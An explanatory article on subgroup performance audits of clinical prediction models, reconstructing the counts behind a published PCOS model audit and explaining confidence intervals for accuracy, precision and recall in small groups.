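# Subgroup performance audits of clinical machine-learning models: small groups, unstable metrics and claims of bias

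## What a subgroup audit measures

A subgroup audit checks whether a clinical prediction model works equally well for different kinds of patient. The auditor groups patients by a trait such as age, body mass index or pregnancy, computes the model's performance separately for each group, and compares the results. This matters because a model that performs well for patients overall may still perform poorly for some groups. Machine-learning researchers more broadly call this procedure disaggregated evaluation, a term that Barocas and colleagues introduced in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021).

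Many clinical test sets are small, and dividing them into subgroups leaves even fewer patients in each. A subgroup's percentage may then be based on only a dozen patients and change by several points when the model classifies one of them differently. An auditor can therefore mistake chance for bias, or miss a real failure because the data included too few of the patients it affects.

### From a risk score to four counts

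Most clinical models produce a risk score, an estimated probability between 0 and 1 that the patient has the disease. A score alone doesn't determine treatment, so someone has to choose a threshold. The model then flags every patient whose score reaches it.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice of threshold with ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Clinicians often offer advanced surgery to women whose estimated risk is above 10%. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, on the view that missing a cancer is nine times worse than operating too heavily on a benign tumour. The threshold is a medical judgement about how harmful each kind of error is, and Van Calster and colleagues object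 to choosing it to optimise a statistic.

Once a threshold is set, each patient falls into one of four groups. The model flags true positives, who have the disease, and false positives, who don't. It doesn't flag false negatives, who have the disease, or true negatives, who don't.

In a hypothetical group of 100 women, 30 have the disease. The model flags 32 women, 24 of whom have it. That gives 24 true positives, 8 false positives, 6 false negatives and 62 true negatives. All the metrics in a basic audit are fractions calculated from these four numbers.

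| Metric | Fraction | Invented group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correctly classified patients ÷ all patients | 86 ÷ 100 = 86% |
| Precision | true positives ÷ flagged patients | 24 ÷ 32 = 75% |
| Recall | true positives ÷ patients with the disease | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ patients without the disease | 8 ÷ 70 = 11% |

Medical papers usually call precision the positive predictive value and recall the sensitivity. The two are easy to confuse because they share a numerator. Recall is the share of women known to be ill whom the model flagged, while precision is the share of flagged women who are ill, which is what a doctor seeing a flagged patient wants to know.

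Each metric has its own denominator. In the invented group, accuracy is calculated over all 100 patients, recall over the 30 who are sick, and precision over the 32 the model flagged. If the model had missed one more sick woman, accuracy would have dropped by one point, to 85%, and recall by more than three, to 77%. The denominator of precision depends on the model as well as on the patients, so a model that flags few people has a precision based on few people, however large the group.

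Metrics calculated from the same predictions can give very different impressions of a model. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model gave 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives. Recall was therefore 95%, precision 72%, accuracy 79% and the false positive rate 36%. A reader who saw only the recall would think the model superb, but might refuse to use it after seeing only the false positive rate.

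Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. In *A clinically interpretable machine learning model for early detection of diabetic retinopathy*, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the model's recall from 64% to 43% and increased its precision from 44% to 64%. An audit of recall or precision therefore measures a model at a particular threshold, and the same model might show a different gap between subgroups at another.

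### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with the test set, the patients whose data developers kept out of training to measure the model's performance. The auditor chooses which traits to examine. Some, such as sex, are already recorded as categories. Others, such as age, are continuous, and the auditor has to divide them into bands, for instance under 25, 25 to 35, and over 35. The data don't determine the cutoffs, and the bands can put similar patients, such as women aged 24 and 26, in different groups.

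*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard approach, which is to divide the test set by group and compute each metric for each group using only that group's patients. Suppose 20 of the 100 hypothetical women are under 25.

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20 | 80 |
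| True positives | 4 | 20 |
| False positives | 2 | 6 |
| False negatives | 2 | 4 |
| True negatives | 12 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Precision | 67% | 77% |
| Recall | 67% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 11% |

The model does worse on every measure for the younger women, and an auditor might well report that it underperforms in the young, but recall in that group is calculated from only six sick women. If the model had caught five of the six instead of four, recall would have been 83%, the same as in the older group.

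The last step is to compare the results, and audits differ in how they do this too. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, compare each group with the full test set. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, subtract the worst group's figure from the best group's. The choice changes the size of the gap. In the invented example, the younger women's recall is 17 points below the older women's but only 13 below the whole group's, because the whole group includes the younger women.

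Splitting patients by several traits at once quickly produces very small groups. Herlihy and colleagues had a test set of 5,000 people with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 possible groups based on sex, age and race or ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 patients. If a group has no sick patients, its recall is undefined because the denominator is zero.

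### Which groups, and why

Auditors split patients by three broad kinds of trait, and the reasons for doing so differ.

Age, sex and race are protected traits, which means that discrimination law in many countries restricts unequal treatment based on them, so auditing a model by these traits is as much about justice as about medicine. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, chose sex, age, race and type of health insurance (a rough stand-in for income) because doctors have a history of missing disease in women, Black patients and the poor. A model trained on those doctors' records may repeat the pattern, and it may do so even if the trait is left out of its inputs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, fitted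 a simple classifier to the internal representation of a chest X-ray model that had not been given patients' race. The classifier identified Black patients well above chance, whereas three radiologists looking at the same images did barely better than chance.

Body mass index and pregnancy are clinical states, and the case for auditing them is mostly biological. The disease may look different in these patients, or its signs may be harder to detect. In *An Explainable and Fair AI Tool for PCOS Risk Assessment*, Khan and Tabassum (2025) audited a model for polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a common hormonal disorder, by both traits. They reasoned that obesity affects the form the disorder takes and that the hormones of pregnancy may obscure it.

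Khan and Tabassum also audited two behaviours, exercise and eating fast food, on the grounds that patients can change them. This seems the weakest of the three cases. A person may move from one group to the other within a month, and a yes-or-no answer about fast food is a poor measure of diet. Behaviour can still matter to a model that uses weight or blood tests as inputs, but an auditor should have some such mechanism in mind, since each added trait makes it more likely that a gap will appear by chance. The kinds of trait also overlap. Age, for example, is a protected trait that also changes the course of many diseases.

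### What would count as equal performance

An auditor needs a standard of equality to call a model fair or unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) set out the usual ones in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Equalized odds requires the same recall and the same false positive rate in every group. Predictive parity requires the same precision. Equal calibration requires that a given risk score correspond to the same rate of disease in every group, so that a score of 0.3 indicates the same risk for a Black patient as for a white one.

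A good model may not meet all three criteria, because many fairness criteria are mathematically incompatible, as Neher and Wolfson (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. Pfohl and colleagues explain the most important conflict, which arises when one group has more disease than another. A model that predicts risk well in both groups will then have equal calibration but, in general, unequal recall and false positive rates.

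Roller and colleagues describe a model that sorted patients by urgency in a German emergency department. In the most urgent category, recall was 87% for men and 85% for women, while precision was 27% for men and 16% for women. The model is close to fair if fairness means equal recall, but far from it if fairness means equal precision. The right standard depends on which error does more harm. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give priority to missed disease, because a patient whom the model wrongly declares healthy may get care late or not at all, while a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor.

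### A failure behind good overall figures

The best argument for auditing is a model that had good overall figures but did badly at the task that mattered. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to examine a model that detects collapsed lungs. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.87, in line with published results.

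A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is the common treatment. When the radiologist labelled the test images for drains, 80% of the collapsed lungs had one in the picture. The AUC was 0.94 and precision was 90% on these cases, compared with 0.77 and 60% on cases without a drain. The model had apparently learned to respond to the tube. It did much worse on patients with an untreated collapsed lung, which can kill, than on those doctors had already treated. The average mostly reflected its performance on treated patients because they made up most of the cases.

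An audit by age and sex would probably have missed this, because the collection had no label for drains until the radiologist added one. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups by their appearance and the model's output. Accuracy was below 60% in some groups and near 90% in most, while no group defined by recorded traits had accuracy that low. Part of that spread comes from grouping by the model's output, since the model makes more errors on images with middling scores than on those with extreme ones. Still, the result is a reason for caution when an audit finds no disparity. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, lists three readings of such a finding: there is no disparity, the auditor looked at the wrong traits, or the group was too small for the test to detect one.

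### Four sources of a gap

An audit that finds a gap is as open to interpretation as one that finds none, because an observed difference in a metric can arise in four ways.

Gaps between subgroups can arise by chance, because the test set is only one of many possible samples of patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models wrongly declared women and younger patients healthy more often than others in two large X-ray collections, but that men and patients over 80 fared worst in a third. One explanation they offer is that the third test set had only 37 images labelled "no finding" from patients over 80. Testing on more patients would reduce the gaps due to chance, but not those with other causes.

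**Prevalence and case mix.** Groups differ in how common the disease is and in how hard their patients are to classify. Precision tends to be lower where the disease is rarer, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally across groups whose patients differ.

**Faulty records.** An audit can only compare predictions with records, so faulty records can create a gap between groups or conceal one. Checking by hand, Roller and colleagues found that about 30% of the urgency labels in the emergency department data were wrong. A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues describe a widely used program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Black patients were considerably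 sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients.

**Model bias** is a systematic failure of the model for a group that would persist in new patients. Many authors use "bias" more loosely, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues apply it to any difference in performance between groups, but such a difference could come from any of the other three sources. The collapsed-lung detector is biased in the narrower sense because it will keep missing patients who have not yet had a drain as long as it responds to the drain.

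## The patients behind one published audit of a PCOS model

Khan and Tabassum found gaps between younger and older women, between pregnant and non-pregnant women, and between several other groups. Any of the four sources could have produced these gaps. Their table gives only percentages and doesn't show how many patients each gap is based on. Readers can work out those numbers, though, and many are very small.

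### The data and the model

The PCOS audit uses a public dataset of 541 women from ten hospitals in Kerala, India. *AutoPCOS*, a 2026 paper on a diagnostic system for the disorder, describes it as one of two widely adopted PCOS datasets on the data-sharing site Kaggle. *Machine-Aided Self-diagnostic Prediction Models for Polycystic Ovary Syndrome* (Zigarelli, Jia and Lee, 2022) analysed 526 of the women, who were aged 20 to 48, with a median age of 31. About 39% were pregnant, 24% exercised regularly and 51% ate fast food.

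PCOS is far more common in this dataset than among women in general. The 2026 study *Expert knowledge-based weighted K-means clustering for polycystic ovary syndrome phenotype identification* reports 177 cases among the 541 women (32.7%), while Khan and Tabassum give a prevalence of 6 to 13% among women of reproductive age.

The dataset covers body measurements, symptoms, blood tests, ultrasound results and habits. Khan and Tabassum set aside a fifth of the women as a test set and trained three kinds of model on the rest. For the audit they chose a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its most influential input was the number of follicles in the ovaries. Zigarelli and colleagues note that doctors also use this count to diagnose PCOS.

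Khan and Tabassum then divided the test set by age, body mass index, pregnancy, length of marriage, exercise and fast food. They reported accuracy, precision and recall for each of the 14 resulting categories, 42 figures in all, but gave no group sizes or confidence intervals. They used Fairlearn, an open-source library that can produce both. The *Confidence Interval Estimation* page of its user guide shows group sizes in a worked example and warns of noise in small groups.

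### Recovering the counts

A percentage from a small group is a fraction with a small denominator, and few such fractions round to the same three decimals. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, use this fact to check published results. Given the numbers of patients with and without the disease, their method tries every combination of true positives and true negatives and keeps those that reproduce all the reported metrics within rounding. If no combination works, either the metrics or the description of the experiment must be wrong.

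More than one combination may fit the reported metrics, especially if they are heavily rounded. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, ran the check on an invented test set of 1,000 patients. Nine combinations fitted three metrics reported to two decimals, but only one fitted the same metrics reported to four.

The PCOS audit reports its metrics to three decimals but doesn't report the number of women with and without PCOS, so the group sizes and errors have to be worked out from the metrics. For women under 25, precision was 0.571, recall 0.800 and accuracy 0.692. The smallest whole numbers that give this precision and recall are 4 out of 7 and 4 out of 5, which means 4 true positives, 3 false positives and 1 false negative. An accuracy of 0.692 means that 30.8% of the group was misclassified, so these four errors imply a group of 13 women, with the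 remaining 5 being true negatives.

Doubling all four counts would give the same percentages, but every split divides the same test set, which limits the possible totals. The smallest total that fits the two fast-food rows is 108 women, in groups of 60 and 48, and the next is 156. A fifth of 541 is about 108, so the test set had 108 women. Of these, 28 had PCOS, and the model produced 21 true positives, 6 false positives, 7 false negatives and 74 true negatives. With those totals fixed, only one set of counts fits each of the other rows.

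| Group | Women | True pos. | False pos. | False neg. | True neg. | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 69.2% | 57.1% | 80.0% |
| 25–35 | 66 | 13 | 2 | 4 | 47 | 90.9% | 86.7% | 76.5% |
| Over 35 | 29 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Normal weight | 66 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 49 | 90.9% | 73.3% | 84.6% |
| Overweight | 33 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 81.8% | 77.8% | 63.6% |
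| Obese | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 88.9% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Not pregnant | 74 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 53 | 89.2% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Pregnant | 34 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 85.3% | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Married 5 years or less | 39 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 84.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Married over 5 years | 68 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 46 | 89.7% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| No regular exercise | 82 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 58 | 87.8% | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| Regular exercise | 26 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 88.5% | 77.8% | 87.5% |
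| No fast food | 60 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 47 | 88.3% | 54.5% | 75.0% |
| Fast food | 48 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 27 | 87.5% | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| **All women** | **108** | **21** | **6** | **7** | **74** | **88.0%** | **77.8%** | **75.0%** |

The percentages for the 14 groups come from Khan and Tabassum. The counts and the bottom row are reconstructed, and only the original predictions could confirm them. The other five splits all add up to the same four totals, which would be very unlikely if the counts were wrong. The two groups for length of marriage add up to 107 women, one true negative fewer than the other splits. This may be because the public data file has no length of marriage for one woman, who would be in neither group if she was in the test set.

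The reconstruction disagrees with the rest of the paper in two places. Khan and Tabassum's headline accuracy is 90.8%, but the recovered counts give 95 correct out of 108, or 88.0%. The headline figure comes from a comparison of six versions of the models, whose accuracies all correspond to 97, 98 or 99 correct out of 109. None of those accuracies is possible with 108 women, so the headline figure and the audit must come from different test sets. Baygin and colleagues caution that inconsistent figures don't prove an error in the underlying experiment, and here the cause may simply be a dropped record. The discrepancy still matters when comparing a subgroup with the average, because accuracy in pregnant women is 5.5 percentage points below the headline figure but only 2.7 below the average for the women in the audit.

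The other disagreement is in the number of women with PCOS. Khan and Tabassum describe a stratified split, which keeps the share of women with PCOS the same in the training and test sets. A stratified test set of 108 women would include about 35 with PCOS, but the recovered number is 28. Khan and Tabassum may have drawn a separate, unstratified split for the audit.

### The same thirteen errors

The model misclassified 13 of the 108 women. Of these, 4 were under 25, 6 were between 25 and 35, and 3 were over 35. The same 13 errors split 6, 6 and 1 by weight, 8 and 5 by pregnancy, 6 and 7 by length of marriage, 10 and 3 by exercise, and 7 and 6 by fast food.

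The 42 percentages therefore provide much less evidence than they seem to. Five of the six false positives were women who didn't eat fast food, and three of the six were under 25. At least two women must be in both groups, so the low precision in the two groups partly reflects the same mistakes. Of the seven women with PCOS whom the model missed, six didn't exercise and five ate fast food, so at least four were in both groups. Khan and Tabassum acknowledge that they didn't study combinations of traits. Without the individual records, nobody can tell whether the four errors in women under 25 have more to do with age, pregnancy, weight or none of these.

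### Moving one patient

Changing the model's answer for one patient and recomputing a percentage shows how much that percentage depends on individual patients. In the table below, an error means a misclassified woman for accuracy, a missed case for recall and a false positive for precision.

| Published figure | Count | With one more error | With one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, under 25: 69.2% | 9 of 13 | 61.5% | 76.9% |
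| Accuracy, over 35: 89.7% | 26 of 29 | 86.2% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy, pregnant: 85.3% | 29 of 34 | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy, not pregnant: 89.2% | 66 of 74 | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| Recall, under 25: 80.0% | 4 of 5 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Recall, normal weight: 84.6% | 11 of 13 | 76.9% | 92.3% |
| Recall, regular exercise: 87.5% | 7 of 8 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Precision, obese: 100% | 3 of 3 | 75.0% | already 100% |
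| Precision, no fast food: 54.5% | 6 of 11 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Precision, fast food: 93.8% | 15 of 16 | 88.2% | 100% |

In their abstract, Khan and Tabassum highlight the model's 69.2% accuracy in women under 25 as an age-related disparity. The model classified 9 of the 13 women in this group correctly. One more correct answer would have raised the accuracy by almost eight points, but it would still have been the lowest of any group, so this gap is less fragile than some of the others. A significance test would be needed to assess whether the gap is larger than expected by chance.

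The abstract also highlights perfect precision in obese women as a sign that the model is robust across forms of PCOS. The model flagged three obese women, and all three had PCOS. If it had also flagged one of the five healthy obese women, precision would have been 75%, slightly below the 77.8% for the whole test set. The model also missed one of the four obese women with PCOS, which precision doesn't reflect.

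The gap for pregnancy is smaller and comes from larger groups. The model was right about 29 of 34 pregnant women and 66 of 74 others, a difference of 3.9 points. One more correct prediction among the pregnant women would have cut the difference to about one point, and a second would have reversed it. Khan and Tabassum also report that the model performed best in women aged 25 to 35, but one more correct prediction in the over-35 group would have given that group the higher accuracy.

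In Khan and Tabassum's table, women under 25 have the highest recall of the three age groups, at 80.0% against 76.5% and 66.7%. Yet they write that younger women had lower recall, and infer that early PCOS is harder to detect. The data hardly support the opposite conclusion, that PCOS is easier to detect in younger women, because the model found four of only five women under 25 with PCOS. If it had found three, their recall would have been 60.0%, the lowest of the three groups.

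Precision would still be much higher for women who ate fast food than for women who didn't (88.2% against 60.0%) if the first group had one more false positive and the second had one fewer. But the gap may reflect prevalence rather than a flaw in the model, since PCOS was much more common among the fast-food eaters (20 of 48 women) than among the others (8 of 60).

Moving one patient is a crude check because a new sample of women would differ by many patients, which a confidence interval takes into account.

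### The explanations on offer

Khan and Tabassum offer a biological or behavioural explanation for most of the gaps. Such an explanation usually implies a particular type of error, so the recovered counts allow a partial test.

Khan and Tabassum attribute the low accuracy in younger women to underdiagnosis and to early PCOS being harder to detect. If so, the model should miss many cases in this group, but it missed only one. The other three errors were false positives, which follicle counts might explain. The counts fall slightly with age in this dataset and the model relies heavily on them, so a healthy young woman's higher count might lead it to predict PCOS. This explanation sounds just as plausible, but it rests on only three women. To support either explanation, an auditor would need data on many more young women and would have to show that the predicted type of error was more common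 among them than among older women with similar follicle counts. Khan and Tabassum also describe the under-25 group as adolescents and young adults, but the youngest woman in the dataset was 20, so it provides no evidence about adolescents.

The paper suggests that hormonal changes in pregnancy can mimic the symptoms of PCOS, which should lead the model to flag more healthy women. It flagged 2 of 23 healthy pregnant women (9%) and 4 of 57 healthy women who weren't pregnant (7%). The paper also suggests that these changes can hide the disorder, which should lead to more missed cases. The model missed 3 of 11 pregnant women with PCOS (27%) and 4 of 17 women with PCOS who weren't pregnant (24%). Neither difference is enough to support a hormonal explanation. Better evidence would be hormone levels that differed in the expected way between the pregnant women the model got right and those it got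 wrong, or predictions for the same women before and during pregnancy.

Khan and Tabassum treat weight inconsistently. They take the recall of 84.6% in women of normal weight as evidence that the model can detect PCOS in lean women, yet later list lean women among those at greater risk of misclassification. Of the three weight groups, the model was most accurate for women of normal weight. It was least accurate for overweight women, with 6 errors among 33, twice the error rate for women of normal weight. This nine-point difference is more than double the one for pregnancy, but Khan and Tabassum do not explain it and describe accuracy as good in all weight groups.

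The paper links the better results in women married for more than five years to reproductive history, but also says that length of marriage made no major difference. Length of marriage is a poor stand-in for reproductive history, and it rises with age (correlation 0.66 in the dataset), so a comparison would at least have to be among women of similar age. The dataset records abortions, which reflect reproductive history more directly.

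The paper suggests that active women may have more stable health profiles. The evidence is a recall of 7 of 8 for active women against 14 of 20 for the others. The paper also suggests that women who eat fast food have clearer metabolic patterns. An auditor could collect data to test both ideas. The first would need repeated measurements showing that active women's health varied less. The second would need metabolic results that separated women with PCOS from those without it better among fast-food eaters, after allowing for the groups' different disease rates.

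Khan and Tabassum used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction, to rank the inputs across the whole test set. They could also have applied it separately to the 13 misclassified women to see, for instance, whether follicle counts had raised the predictions for the three young false positives above the threshold. That would have explained the model's behaviour in those cases, but it would not have shown whether the same thing would happen in other women.

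Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem in clinical trials, where a treatment may appear to work better in one group of patients than in another. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a protocol for a review of such claims, lists eleven criteria for judging them. Several also apply to audits. They cover whether the researchers stated the hypothesis in advance, predicted the direction of the difference correctly and tested only a few hypotheses, whether chance is an unlikely explanation, and whether other studies find the same difference. ICEMAN, a newer instrument described in *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, also covers advance predictions, earlier evidence and chance.

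The PCOS audit meets few of these criteria. Khan and Tabassum give a reason for examining each trait, and for age, weight and pregnancy they cite earlier research. But they rarely say which metric they expect to be lower in which group, and they compare 14 categories on three metrics without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. They also use a single dataset, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

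The audit nevertheless bases recommendations on the gaps between subgroups. It proposes adding pregnancy-specific inputs for pregnant women, markers of insulin resistance for lean women, and anti-Müllerian hormone, a blood marker related to the number of follicles, for women under 25. It also suggests that its findings could inform guidelines on earlier screening of younger and non-obese women. The public dataset already includes anti-Müllerian hormone, and the case for adding inputs for women under 25 is based on four errors, only one of which was a missed case of PCOS.

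## How far chance moves accuracy, precision and recall

Khan and Tabassum tested their model on 108 women. Another 108 women from the same hospitals would have produced different percentages with the same model. An auditor can estimate the size of this variation from the counts alone, because accuracy, precision and recall are all proportions. Each is k successes divided by a denominator of d patients. For accuracy in women under 25, k is 9 and d is 13.

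### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose a model has a true recall of p, meaning the share of sick patients it would flag if the supply of them were unlimited. Each sick patient in the test set then counts as 1 with probability p, if the model flags the patient, and otherwise as 0. A quantity of this kind has a variance of p(1 − p). If the patients are independent of one another, their variances add up, so k has a variance of d × p(1 − p). Dividing k by d to get the recall divides the variance by d², which leaves p(1 − p)/d. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed recall and the true one:

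standard error = √(p(1 − p)/d)

The same formula applies to accuracy and precision, each with its own denominator d. For a true value p of 80% and five patients, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/5) = 0.179, or about 18 percentage points. Because d is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many patients. The standard error is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%.

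A rough 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed value. The table shows this interval for an observed value of 80%, next to the more reliable Wilson interval, which is described below.

| Patients in denominator | Observed | Standard error (points) | Rough 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 17.9 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
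| 10 | 8 of 10 | 12.6 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 of 20 | 8.9 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 of 50 | 5.7 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 of 100 | 4.0 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 of 200 | 2.8 | 74% to 86% | 74% to 85% |
| 400 | 320 of 400 | 2.0 | 76% to 84% | 76% to 84% |

With ten patients, an observed recall of 80% is compatible with a model that misses anywhere from one in seventeen cases to half of them. Even with 100 patients, the interval spans about 16 percentage points, more than most of the gaps in the PCOS audit.

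### Why recall and precision are less certain than accuracy

Recall usually has a larger standard error than accuracy because it is calculated only from the patients who have the condition. In the PCOS test set, the model classified 95 of 108 patients correctly (standard error 3.1 percentage points) and detected 21 of the 28 who had the condition (8.2 points). Among pregnant women, it classified 29 of 34 correctly (6.1 points) and detected 8 of 11 cases (13.4 points).

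The difference between the standard errors of recall and accuracy depends mainly on prevalence. If the two metrics have the same value, the standard error of recall is larger by a factor of 1/√prevalence. That factor is about 2 in the PCOS test set, where 26% of the women had the disorder, and above 3 where 10% of patients are sick. But a recall close to 100% can vary less by chance than an accuracy close to 50%, because the standard error also depends on the metric's value.

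Precision is harder to interpret because its denominator, the number of patients the model flags, changes with the threshold. At the audit's threshold, the PCOS model flagged 27 women, 21 of them correctly, for a precision of 78% (Wilson interval 59% to 89%). If a stricter threshold had flagged only 12 women, 11 of them correctly, precision would have risen to 92%, but the interval would have widened slightly, from 30 percentage points to 34 (65% to 99%).

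The number of flagged patients also changes from sample to sample. The model flagged three of the nine obese women. If it flags a third of obese women in general, it would flag one or none in about 14% of new samples of nine, and five or more in about another 14%. An auditor therefore can't fix the denominator of precision by recruiting a set number of patients. The number of sick patients varies between samples too, but an auditor can control it by recruiting patients whose diagnosis is already known.

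The usual intervals for a proportion can be used for precision if the patients are independent. Baygin and colleagues list a fixed denominator among the assumptions behind these intervals, and the denominator of precision, the number of flagged patients, varies from sample to sample. The assumption is met by treating that number as fixed at its observed value, so that the true positives are a count of successes out of a known total. The interval then describes how precision would vary across samples with the same number of flagged patients.

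### The textbook interval and its failures

The rough interval in the table is the Wald interval, which most introductory statistics courses teach:

k/d ± 1.96 × √((k/d)(1 − k/d)/d)

It assumes that the observed proportion follows a bell curve around the true proportion, p, and can replace p in the standard error. Both approximations are poor when there are few patients or when p is close to 0 or 100%.

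One symptom is an impossible upper limit, such as the 115% in the first row of the table. This happens whenever a model makes one or two errors among five or more patients, or three errors among 14 or more. A more serious symptom is that when the model makes no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even if the group has only three patients.

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have a coverage of about 95%. If a model with a true recall of 90% is tested on ten sick patients, it will flag all ten in 35% of samples. The Wald interval will then be a single point at 100%, which excludes the true recall. Across all possible results, the interval's coverage is only 65%.

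More patients improve the Wald interval's coverage, but not steadily. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its exact coverage for many sample sizes. For a true value of 50%, coverage was 95.1% with 17 observations but 90.4% with 18. For a true value of 20%, it was 94.6% with 30 observations and 92.8% with 98. The figures for 80% are the same as for 20%, since the formula treats successes and failures alike. Coverage jumps because k is a whole number, so only d + 1 intervals are possible. A small change in d or p can push the true value just outside one of them, and coverage then drops by the full probability of the k that gives that interval.

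Brown and colleagues show that the Wald interval's coverage can fall short even when the expected numbers of successes and failures both meet the minimum that textbooks often advise, which is five or ten. With 40 observations and a true value of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, yet the coverage is 91.9%.

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, doesn't put the observed proportion into the standard error. It considers each possible true value p, works out the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed proportion lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the limits gives

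(k + z²/2)/(d + z²) ± z/(d + z²) × √(k(d − k)/d + z²/4)

where z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84. For the 9 correct predictions among 13 women under 25, the first term is 10.92/16.84 = 0.648 and the second is 0.225, so the interval runs from 42% to 87%. Its midpoint is 65% rather than the observed 69%, because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, as though the auditor had added about four patients and the model had been right about two of them.

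This suggests a shortcut, the Agresti–Coull interval, which applies the Wald formula after adding two successes and two failures. For women under 25, the adjusted count is 11 of 17, and the interval is again 42% to 87%. In very small groups, the upper limit can still exceed 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. If k results are correct, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the true value at which k or more correct results would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the true value at which k or fewer would have that probability. For 3 correct out of 3, the lower limit solves p³ = 0.025, so it is 29%. The interval's coverage is never below 95% but is often well above it, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

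The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the auditor assumes about p before seeing any data. Here the prior is Beta(½, ½), which allows every value from 0 to 100% and gives somewhat more weight to the extremes. Updating it with the data gives Beta(k + ½, d − k + ½), whose 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the interval's limits. By convention, the upper limit is 100% if there are no errors, and the lower limit is 0 if there are no successes. A Bayesian can say that the true value lies in the interval with 95% probability, given the prior. The other intervals don't allow that statement about a single result, because their 95% refers to repeated samples.

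In the example of ten sick patients and a true recall of 90%, the Wald interval has a coverage of 65%, the Wilson interval 93%, and the other two intervals 99%. Larger comparisons show similar results.

- Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases with true values between 50% and 95%. At high true values and with fewer than 50 cases, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals stayed close to 95% or above.
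- Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, which pose the same statistical problem as patients. Even with 100 questions, the coverage of the Wald interval was 92.5%. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior performed well at every size.
- André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, based their simulations on the outputs of 19 real models, each applied to 12 medical classification tasks. With ten patients, the Wilson interval for accuracy typically had a coverage close to 95%, but it was also about 50 points wide.

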